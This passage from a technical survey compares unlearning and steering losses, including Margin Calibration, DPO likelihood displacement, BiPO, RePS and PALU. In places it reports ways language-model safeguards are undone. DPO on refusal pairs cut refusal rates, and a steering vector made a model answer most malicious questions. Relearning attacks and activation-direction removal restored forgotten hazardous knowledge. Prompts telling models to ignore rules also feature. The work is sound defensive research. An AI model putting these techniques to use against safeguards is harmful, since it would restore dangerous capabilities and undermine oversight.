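This function, the softplus, is a smooth version of the hinge. It pushes the unwanted logit down with strength $\sigma(\kappa(m - m_{\text{ref}}))$, pushes the competitor's logit up with the same strength, and has no direct effect on the other logits. The strength is nearly 1 when the margin is one unit above the reference, 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.007 when the margin is one unit below.

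The first step therefore acts at full strength, lowering the logit of "Historical" and raising that of "Romance" by the same amount, and leaves "Crime" unchanged. If the reference margin is −4, the margin between the two logits reaches it after about three units of time, when "Romance" has a probability of 0.96 and the other two words have about 0.02 each. The replacement problem remains, but here the loss almost stops changing the logits once the margin reaches the reference.

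Unlike the other losses, this loss is fast on memorised text, because its gradient doesn't depend on how certain the model is. The table shows how long each loss takes to lower a token's probability to 0.01 in the one-logit example. The margin hinge is set to stop at the margin corresponding to that probability.

| Starting probability | Gradient ascent with a floor | Unlikelihood | Inverted hinge | Margin hinge |
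|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 103 | 54 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 106 | 61 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 9.4 |

Setting the level from a reference model also protects words like "of". If the reference model gives "of" as high a probability as the trained model does, the hinge does little to lower it. The rounded corner weakens this protection, since a token already at its reference level still receives half the full push until it is about one unit lower. Yin and colleagues found this leftover pressure on common words in some of their runs and recovered part of the lost utility by switching the hinge off where the reference model is confident.

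Margin Calibration is a short extra stage after another unlearning method. It trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter for 80 steps. Training still uses the earlier method's loss, along with a KL penalty, weighted at 0.05, that keeps predictions on general instructions close to the reference model's. Yin and colleagues used the same settings for every model and method.

### Recovery after retraining

Across the 14 methods on the 1B model, the extra stage reduced the average ROUGE-L after retraining on 20 examples from 0.41 to 0.18. It lowered the score in all 97 combinations of model, benchmark and starting method that Yin and colleagues tried. The advantage shrinks as the attacker gets more data. These are averages over the 14 methods:

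| Forget examples used for retraining | Unlearned models | After Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Stronger attacks gave similar results on the five starting methods that Yin and colleagues tested most closely. Larger adapters, full fine-tuning on 50 examples and a trained 100-token prompt all recovered less from the calibrated models than from the uncalibrated ones. Before calibration, seven NPO variants, most of them designed to resist relearning, did no better than plain NPO, averaging 0.41 against its 0.35.

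It is less clear what these scores measure. In the inverted-hinge experiments, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 models that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.40 and 0.43 on questions about them without any retraining, because the answers share so much phrasing with the questions. Those figures don't carry over exactly to other models, but an unlearned model that scores 0.41 after retraining may have recovered only the usual form of an answer. Running the same attack on a model that never trained on the forget set would show how much of the 0.41 is real recovery. If that model also scored about 0.4, a score of 0.18 would mean that calibration had damaged the unlearned model's general ability to answer this kind of question.

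For the same reason, the drop in the MUSE-News average from 0.053 to 0.006 is weak evidence. A model that scored 0.053 had recovered almost nothing to begin with.

Measurements during the attack give another reason to doubt the explanation. Yin and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far retraining can raise the margin, then tracked three calibrated models as they retrained them. The margin rose by 102 units for the model that started from gradient ascent with a retain term, 7.2 for NPO and 1.0 for UNDIAL. The proven limits were 12,641, 335 and 53, far too loose to guarantee anything. Before the attack, the first two models were 91 and 4.0 units below the reference, so retraining probably carried both back above it, though the two measurements don't use exactly the same samples and positions. Their word overlap was still lower than without calibration, so something other than a margin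 below the reference seems to have kept it low.

### The price of crossing

Margin Calibration lowered average TOFU utility from 0.27 to 0.11 when Yin and colleagues scored both versions the same way. Across the other models and forget-set sizes, utility improved in only 6 of 84 comparisons. General knowledge suffered less. On the 3B and 8B models, MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.03 of its previous value for 11 of the 14 methods, but on the 1B model it fell close to chance for three of them. Yin and colleagues conclude that the drop in utility is limited to TOFU. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it provides little evidence of whether a model can still write a proper answer.

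Their ablation on the 1B model covers five starting methods, though they ran gradient ascent from only one of them. Without any extra stage, the five averaged 0.44 after retraining.

| Extra training | Utility | Overlap before retraining | Overlap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Margin hinge alone | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Margin hinge and a hinge on retained text | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.173 |
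| Margin hinge and KL penalty (the full method) | 0.149 | 0.066 | 0.184 |

Gradient ascent has the best relearning score, but it destroyed the model. In the other rows, adding the KL penalty raised utility by 0.058 and lowered resistance to retraining by 0.027. Even with that gain, the full method's utility is so low that few developers would release the model.

The starting method also affects the trade-off between utility and the score after retraining. SimNPO followed by calibration scored only 0.025 after retraining and had a utility of 0.18. RMU, which works on internal representations, scored 0.029 with a utility of zero. Plain NPO kept the most utility, 0.21, but its score after retraining fell only from 0.35 to 0.25.

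Most runs went far below the reference margin, even though the hinge was set there. After calibration, the 1B models' margins were on average 31 units below the reference, and in one 8B model the gap was 247. The hinge doesn't pull a margin back up once it is too low. The earlier method's loss is also still running, and if it contains gradient ascent, it keeps pushing the margin down. Large steps on single examples may add to the overshoot, since margins also fell very low in runs where the earlier method's loss fades. The exception is UNDIAL, whose own loss pulls the unwanted token back up whenever it falls below a fixed level. After calibration, its margin was above the reference in four of five settings.

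Overshooting counts against a model in TOFU, where the goal is to resemble a model that was never trained on the authors. Only two of the 14 calibrated models passed the forget-quality threshold, and they were the two whose margins finished just below the reference, by 0.9 and 1.0 units. All 14 had failed before calibration, so finishing near the reference does seem to help, but training with this loss mostly doesn't end there. The two that passed had utilities of 0.04 and 0.07.

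An outsider can also detect the overshoot. A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, and a score of 0.5 means the guess is no better than chance. Calibration lowered the average score of a standard loss-based attack from 0.85 to 0.17. An attacker who reverses the guess turns 0.17 into 0.83, so the forgotten text is almost as easy to pick out as before, now because the model gives it a suspiciously low probability. Averaged over five attacks, the distance from chance fell from 0.33 to 0.32.

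Outside a benchmark, developers don't have a model trained without the forget set, so Yin and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need one. It takes its stopping levels from the original model before unlearning and replaces the KL penalty with a hinge on retained text. This version did almost as well against retraining, with an average only 0.023 higher, but reduced utility further, to 0.07. The unlearned model's margins on the forgotten facts are already far below the original model's, so the hinge on those facts is nearly inactive. This suggests that much of the resistance comes from other parts of the extra stage, such as the continued unlearning loss, or from general damage to the model.

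## Preference pairs for training steering vectors

A preference pair, the training data for DPO, contains a wanted answer and an unwanted one. The wanted answer provides a replacement for the unwanted text, which gradient ascent and unlikelihood loss lack, but training can also lower the loss by making both answers less likely. The methods BiPO and RePS train steering vectors on such pairs.

### The gap between two answers

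For Carmen Montenegro, the unwanted answer might be "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and the wanted one "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in a genre I can't confirm". Call them $y_u$ and $y_w$. The loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities:

$$\Delta = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_u \mid x), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

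(DPO measures each log-probability relative to a reference model and multiplies the gap by $\beta$.)

The derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so training widens the gap with a gradient of size $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. This size is 0.993 at a gap of −5, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. If each answer is a single token, the gap is the difference between two logits. Like the margin hinge, the loss then raises one logit and lowers the other with equal strength, and leaves all other logits alone. The gap never stops growing, but only with the logarithm of training time.

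Training on preference pairs also does not directly change the probability of words that the two answers share at the start. "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in" has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the gap. Gradient ascent and unlikelihood loss lower the probability of those words. Shared words that come after the answers diverge do not cancel, because they follow different text in each answer.

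### Both answers can become less likely

The table shows three ways for training to take the gap from −5 to 5. The loss can't tell them apart.

| | Log-probability, wanted | Log-probability, unwanted | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −5 | −5 | 5.007 |
| Wanted rises, unwanted falls | −4 | −9 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Only the unwanted answer falls | −10 | −15 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Both fall | −30 | −35 | 5 | 0.007 |

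*Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that taking the rejected answer's probability to zero optimises the DPO objective whatever happens to the chosen answer. It adds that the logarithm favours lowering the rejected answer's probability over raising the chosen one's. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 0.69, while raising the chosen answer's from 0.50 to 0.51 widens it by only 0.02. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can go to answers outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely.

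If training could change each logit independently, the wanted token would always gain probability, because its log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p_w + p_u$. But logits share parameters, so the wanted token can lose probability. Suppose one direction in the final activation measures how negative an answer is, and the output rows along it are 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If we train a steering vector to prefer "No" to "Never", the gradient of the gap between their logits along this direction is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The vector therefore moves the activation away from negativity, which lowers the logit of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

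| Shift along the direction | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 0.11 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 3.14 | 0.04 |

The loss has more than halved, and the most likely answer is now "Yes".

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this effect in real models. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the preference loss improves. It is benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

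They fine-tuned three models to answer yes-or-no style prompts with a single token, then trained each on one prompt with DPO. Earlier explanations blamed long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, and this set-up removes the first two. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over | Before | Lowest | Tokens that gained |
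|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is benign, since lower-case "yes" means the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model that can adjust its activations directly, that every other token gains in proportion to how well its output row aligns with the preferred row minus the dispreferred row. When the two answers are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards something unrelated or opposite.

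For longer answers, the activations also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the final activations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_u$ the same for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_u - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

the centered hidden embedding similarity. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs drawn from different parts of the ranking, and the higher the score, the more the preferred answers lost. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answers became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the losses.

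This matters for suppression because the obvious way to isolate an unwanted fact is to write two answers that differ only in that fact. The result on edit distance suggests that similar wording alone isn't the danger, but the score is still worth computing before training. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary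 training term on the preferred answers also raised it, but by less.

### Later work on displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to DPO's derivation. DPO is meant to keep the whole model close to its reference, but its loss can also be derived from an objective that restrains only the answers in the dataset. At the optimum of that weaker objective, every answer in the dataset has at most $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of its reference probability if some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because a dataset usually holds only two answers per prompt.

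Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on pairs of summaries for four passes over the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63 percent became less likely still in every later pass. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8 percent of comparisons after one pass, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four.

Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $\log r$ in the DPO gap with $(\log r)/r$, where $r$ is an answer's probability relative to the reference model. If the wanted answer drops to a tenth of its reference probability, it contributes −23 to the gap instead of −2.3, so the loss penalizes displacement more. A drop in the unwanted answer's probability also counts for more, which makes the loss fade sooner. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6 and 51.0 percent throughout. Preferred summaries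 still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. Displacement would do the most harm on these tasks, because few answers to a maths problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct answer will usually go to a wrong one.

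These experiments trained weights or adapters. A steering vector has far fewer ways to separate two similar answers, so it may be more prone to displacement, but none of the experiments tested this.

### BiPO

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a steering vector with a loss based on DPO. They call the method bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Each pair has one answer $y_T$ that shows a target behaviour, such as seeking power, and one answer $y_O$ that shows the opposite.

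The vector $v$ starts at zero. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of pairs and a random sign $d$, either 1 or −1. It adds $dv$ to the activations of every token at one layer and computes the probability of both answers. It then divides each probability by the one the model gives without the vector and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{dv}(y_T)}{p(y_T)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y_O)}{p(y_O)}\right]\right).$$

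When $d$ is 1, training raises the probability of the target answer relative to the opposite one. When $d$ is −1, the model runs with the vector subtracted, and the minus sign in front of the bracket makes training favour $y_O$ instead. The same vector must therefore promote the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted. Wu and colleagues describe $d$ as a strength drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but Cao and colleagues' algorithm uses only the values −1 and 1.

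The random sign also gives some protection against the loophole. Suppose a long vector damages the model in either direction and lowers $y_O$ by ten units and $y_T$ by five. Adding the vector widens the gap by five, which looks like success. Subtracting it does the same damage, but now $y_O$ is the wanted answer, so the gap narrows by five. Damage that is the same in both directions earns nothing on balance. (This follows from the formula; Cao and colleagues motivate the sign by precision.)

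They trained vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated how strongly open-ended answers showed each behaviour, from 1 to 4. These are the ratings for Llama-2.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Hallucination | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.64 |

Subtracting the vector had a smaller effect than adding it, partly because the ratings start near the bottom of the scale. With the hallucination vector added, the model generated text agreeing that NATO was a rock band.

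Adding a vector trained towards compliance with harmful requests raised the share of malicious questions the model answered from 0 to 73 percent. Subtracting it cut the success rate of an attack that appends a string of optimised characters from 16 percent to zero. Cao and colleagues had optimised those strings against the unsteered model, so the result doesn't show how well this defence would work against an attacker who knew about the vector.

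Accuracy on 1,710 MMLU questions stayed between 45.4 and 46.0 percent with four persona vectors added or subtracted, compared with 45.9 percent without them. Steering did much less damage here than in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. However, Cao and colleagues ran this test only at a steering strength of 1, though they used strengths up to 2 elsewhere.

### Reports that BiPO scales poorly

BiPO did badly on AxBench, which tests whether a steered model can work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, BiPO vectors scored between 0.17 and 0.22, while vectors trained with the ordinary language-modelling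 loss on answers containing the concept scored between 0.57 and 0.79.

Wu and colleagues suggest that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model limits it when the wanted answer is very unusual, such as a reply to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The reference probabilities are constants, so they can't pull the vector back directly, but they determine when the push on it fades. Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −50 and the bridge answer −200. BiPO measures the gap relative to the unsteered model, so it starts at zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, the push has faded to 0.01 of full strength once the bridge answer has gained 46 units on the ordinary one, which leaves it still 104 units behind. Without the reference terms, the gap would start at −150 and the push would stay near full strength for almost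 all of those 150 units.

There is less evidence that BiPO gets worse as models get larger, since it scored about equally poorly on the 2B and 9B models. Because of these poor results, Wu and colleagues left it out of their tests on larger models. They cite a 2025 report on steering Google's Gemini as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. Their comparison also trained BiPO at a fixed strength of 1, while it trained the other methods at many strengths.

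### RePS

Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS, is Wu and colleagues' replacement. It needs an ordinary answer $y$ to each instruction and an answer $y_c$ that contains the concept. One half of the loss adds the vector and treats $y_c$ as the wanted answer. The other half removes the vector's direction from the activations and treats $y$ as the wanted answer. The gaps are

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y_c|}\log p_{+}(y_c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{+}(y), \qquad \Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\log p_{-}(y) - \frac{1}{|y_c|}\log p_{-}(y_c),$$

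where $p_+$ is the model with the vector added and $p_-$ the model with the direction removed. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$.

Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length keeps the gradient from vanishing too early on long answers, as in SimNPO. But if the two answers differ in length, the log-probabilities of a shared opening no longer cancel.

The weight $\beta^+$ is the unsteered model's log-probability for $y$ minus its log-probability for $y_c$, with a minimum of 1, and $\beta^-$ is the same with $y$ and $y_c$ swapped. RePS therefore uses the unsteered model to set these weights, although the gaps contain no reference probabilities.

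A large $\beta^+$ blocks displacement in the first half of the loss, because a drop in the wanted answer's log-probability raises the loss far more than an equal drop in the other answer's lowers it. In the bridge example, $\beta^+$ is 150. The gap $\Delta^+$ is then almost always far below zero, where $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$ is nearly equal to $-\Delta^+$, so this half becomes 150 times the ordinary language-modelling loss on $y_c$ plus a little gradient ascent on $y$. In the suppressing half, $\beta^-$ is 1. If both answers have 100 tokens, its gap without steering is 1.5, where the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only 0.18. On such pairs, RePS mostly trains a vector to promote the concept. This would explain why Wu and colleagues found that RePS vectors had nearly the same directions as vectors trained with the language-modelling loss.

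RePS also samples a strength for every training example, from 2 to 20 on Gemma-2 and from 20 to 200 on Gemma-3, so the vector is trained at strengths like those the engineer will later use. Wu and colleagues found that results varied much less across settings when they sampled strengths.

### Removing a direction instead of adding a vector

In the suppressing half, RePS replaces the activation $h$ with

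$$h - \frac{\max(0,\, h\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

This subtracts the part of the activation that points along the vector $w$ and leaves activations that point the other way unchanged. The size of the change is $\max(0, h\cdot w)/\lVert w\rVert$, which doesn't depend on the length of $w$ and can't exceed the length of $h$.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and a component of 20 along $w$. Removing that component leaves an activation of length 98. If $w$ has length 25, adding it at a strength of −10 changes the component from 20 to −230, so the result points mostly away from $w$ whatever the prompt was. With a longer vector or a larger strength, the component grows until almost nothing of the prompt is left after normalization. Removal never subtracts more than the component already present, whatever the loss, so it would limit gradient ascent too. Because the length of $w$ doesn't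 affect removal, the gradient on $w$ is also always perpendicular to $w$.

Removal can also suppress a concept only up to a limit. Once the component is gone, training can only rotate $w$ towards a more useful direction, and later layers may reconstruct the concept from other parts of the activation. The change may also be small without being selective. If activations have a positive component along $w$ on nearly every prompt, removal changes nearly all of them.

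### Suppression on AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested suppression by adding the finished vectors with negative strengths, not by removal, so the scores don't measure how well removal works by itself.

They had a language model rewrite instructions so that each required the concept, then applied the vector at one layer. The concept score is now higher when the concept is absent from the response. They compared the vector with a written instruction, placed before the user's request, that tells the model to avoid the concept. For the Gemma-2 models, the table gives results at two layers.

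| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The written instruction scored highest in every comparison. On Gemma-2, the two losses scored about the same, and moving the vector to a later layer lowered the score several times more than changing the loss did. On the Gemma-3 models, RePS scored about 0.1 higher than the other loss. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed, and repeated runs in a separate check differed by up to 0.05, so this lead is probably real but small.

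A harmonic mean doesn't show which part scored low. A model that drops the concept completely and follows the instruction perfectly, but scores only 0.5 for fluency, gets 1.0 overall. The vectors scored about the same on Gemma-3.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used 20 simple rules, such as writing in capitals or adding hashtags, and the user told the model to ignore any instruction against them. The table gives Gemma-3's scores with and without this attack. They chose the vectors' strengths on the runs without the attack, so the scores for those runs look slightly better than they should.

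| Method | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Instruction after the request | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The vectors beat the written instruction even without an attack, and the attack hurt them much less. A vector has an advantage here because it leaves no written instruction for the user to argue against. Against a different attack, which fills the prompt with up to 200 examples that break the rule, the RePS vector did about as well on Gemma-3 12B as an instruction placed after the request, though models with such an instruction sometimes repeated it to the user.

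How well the vectors worked depended on the rule. On the 12B model, they worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and replies in a particular language, and less well against the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs. When asked for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals, the steered model replied in ordinary letters but wrote that it was "using all capital letters".

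Wu and colleagues also tested vectors at very high positive strengths. Those trained with the language-modelling loss tended to produce repeated tokens, while RePS vectors produced recognisable phrases and sentence fragments that made little sense.

### Retests in 2026

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compared the two losses again, on vectors that promote a concept. Wu and colleagues had trained at random strengths and searched for the best one afterwards, while the newer paper learns the strength together with the vector. The table gives overall AxBench scores. The vectors in its last two vector rows act on only four prompt tokens.

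| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss, strength chosen afterwards | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| RePS, strength chosen afterwards | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Language-modelling loss, learned strength | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Preference loss, learned strength | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Language-modelling loss, four prompt tokens | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Preference loss, four prompt tokens | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
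| Written instruction | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The preference loss still led in every comparison, but learning the strength cut its lead from 0.09–0.15 to 0.03–0.07. Much of RePS's original advantage seems to have come from how the engineers set the strength. The Gemma scores with the strength chosen afterwards come from Wu and colleagues, so only the Qwen rows repeat that comparison on new runs.

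The retest also used prompts that told the model to leave the concept out. Vectors trained with the preference loss and applied to every token at full strength were the best at keeping the concept in, but they also did the most damage to general knowledge. Gemma-2-9B scored 74.0 percent on a shortened version of MMLU without steering, 54.2 percent with a vector trained on the language-modelling loss and 41.3 percent with one trained on the preference loss. When the vectors were applied to only four prompt tokens, the two losses did about equal damage, with scores of 55.4 and 56.2 percent. The retest did not cover suppression with negative strengths or by removal.

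## Which losses keep suppression targeted

A bound on a loss limits how strongly training pushes a model away from a text, but it doesn't determine which outputs become more likely instead. For a single token, gradient ascent, unlikelihood loss and NPO all move the logits in the same direction and differ only in speed. Where the probability goes depends on which tokens the loss penalises, what replacement, if any, it specifies, and which other texts the engineer trains on.

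Rescaling gradients can also limit the push from the forget loss. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe normalized gradient difference, which rescales the forget and retain gradients to the same length before combining them. The forget loss is still plain gradient ascent, with no lower bound. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, this method kept 40 percent more utility than ordinary gradient difference while forgetting about as well.

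### Rewordings and the squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one reply raises the probability of others, just as it does with single words. Suppose a model answers the question about Carmen Montenegro with the original sentence 60 percent of the time, a rewording of it 30 percent of the time, and something else 10 percent of the time. If training reduces the probability of the original sentence to zero without changing the ratios between the other replies, the model will give a rewording 75 percent of the time, so it will still reveal the fact in most of its replies, down from 90 percent before training.

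*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect, a term from work on fine-tuning. One TOFU question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes. After NPO, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model's new answer, "She mainly writes in English", was still correct.

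To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used beam search to collect varied replies from the model before unlearning, then sorted them by probability into the top 20 percent, the next 40 percent and the rest. A language model rated how close each reply was in meaning to the original answer, and the most probable replies were the closest. The answers of the model unlearned with NPO were slightly less close than that top group, but considerably closer than the answers of a model that had never seen the forget set.

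Li and colleagues also tracked each group's log-probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely replies gained probability at first, while the original answer lost it. This gain lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar "seesaw" for single tokens. When a Llama-2 model had several plausible next tokens, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, and that token could be sensitive too. Gradient ascent went on to suppress the tokens that became most likely, and the probability ended up on random tokens.

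An answer can resemble the original without leaking anything, which is why the comparison with a model that never saw the forget set matters. Li and colleagues print seven more NPO answers as examples of retained knowledge, but in four of them the question supplies the country, city or book title. For example, one question asks how Taipei inspired Wei-Jun Chen's work, and the reply mentions Taipei. Another example is a real leak, because when asked for a further book by Xin Lee Williams, the model gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", which would be very hard to guess.

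### Suppressing the likely alternatives too

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train against the model's own favourite answers as well. Their token-level version replaces the single unwanted token with a mixture $t$. A share $1-\lambda$ stays on the unwanted token, and a share $\lambda$ follows $q$, which is the model's current prediction cut down to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled to sum to one. The loss and its logit gradient are

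$$\ell = \sum_v t_v \log p_v, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = t_v - p_v.$$

If the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is almost the same as $p$, and the gradient is $1-\lambda$ times the gradient-ascent gradient. In the toy vocabulary, with $k=3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first step lowers "Historical" in proportion to 0.08 instead of 0.16 and raises "Romance" in proportion to 0.06 instead of 0.11. Training moves in the same direction at half the speed. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture puts extra downward pressure on the competitors, but the pressure on the unwanted token is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The method can redirect probability only if the top $k$ leave out much of it, or if a temperature setting flattens $q$, an option Li and colleagues mention.

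The sequence-level version is more promising because it adds whole replies sampled from the model to the forget set, either once before training or repeatedly during it. The model would then be trained to forget "She mainly writes in English" as well.

In the sample answers, the token-level model replied that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's works "are predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect", which is fluent but false. The sequence-level model's answer trailed off into "agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language".

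Li and colleagues report that their methods beat the others on both of the language-model judge's scores, naturalness and similarity. The similarity score is hard to interpret. In the printed instructions to the judge, 5 means an identical meaning and higher is better, but in unlearning a high similarity is a failure. Unless the researchers reversed the score afterwards, a higher value would mean that more of the original fact survived.

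Zhai and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. They flatten the model's leading options instead of pushing one of them down. Their method, PALU, lists the $K$ most likely tokens at a sensitive position according to the original model, and keeps that list fixed. It then minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2,$$

which pulls all $K$ logits towards the same value $c$. In the toy vocabulary with $K = 3$, each genre ends with a probability of one third. A synonym on the list can't inherit the lost probability, because the loss flattens it along with the original word. With a larger vocabulary and a low $c$, the listed tokens also lose probability as a group. The loss reaches its minimum at ordinary, finite logits, so the drift that the other bounded losses only slow down comes to an end.

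PALU applies this loss only to the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the theory that these determine how the sentence continues. A KL penalty keeps the predictions for ordinary words near the original model's. The rest of the sensitive phrase is not trained on, which is a weakness if a user supplies the beginning. If training covers only the first token of a street name, someone who types that token may still get the rest of the address.

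The table compares PALU with other methods on the 5 percent TOFU task. "Selected words" is Zhou and colleagues' method, which suppresses only the words that carry the unwanted information.

| Model | Training | Forget quality | Model utility | Fluency | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| | SimNPO | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| | Selected words | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
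| | PALU | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| | Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| | SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| | Selected words | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| | PALU | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| | Never trained on the forget set | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

PALU has the best forget quality and keeps nearly all of the original utility. All the methods in the table easily pass the forget-quality threshold of 0.05, so PALU's utility gain of 0.02 to 0.03 over NPO is the more useful result. None of these columns measures how often a model gives the fact in other words, so the table doesn't show whether flattening prevents squeezing.

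Some knowledge also survives that rewording the question would not reveal. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment that removed certain directions from the activations of a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Without any change to the weights, the model's accuracy on the subject returned to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. They classify most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour and find none that reliably removes the knowledge.

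### Penalising only some of the words

Most words in an unwanted text are ordinary. Token selection avoids suppressing them by limiting which tokens the loss targets, which a bound on the loss cannot do.

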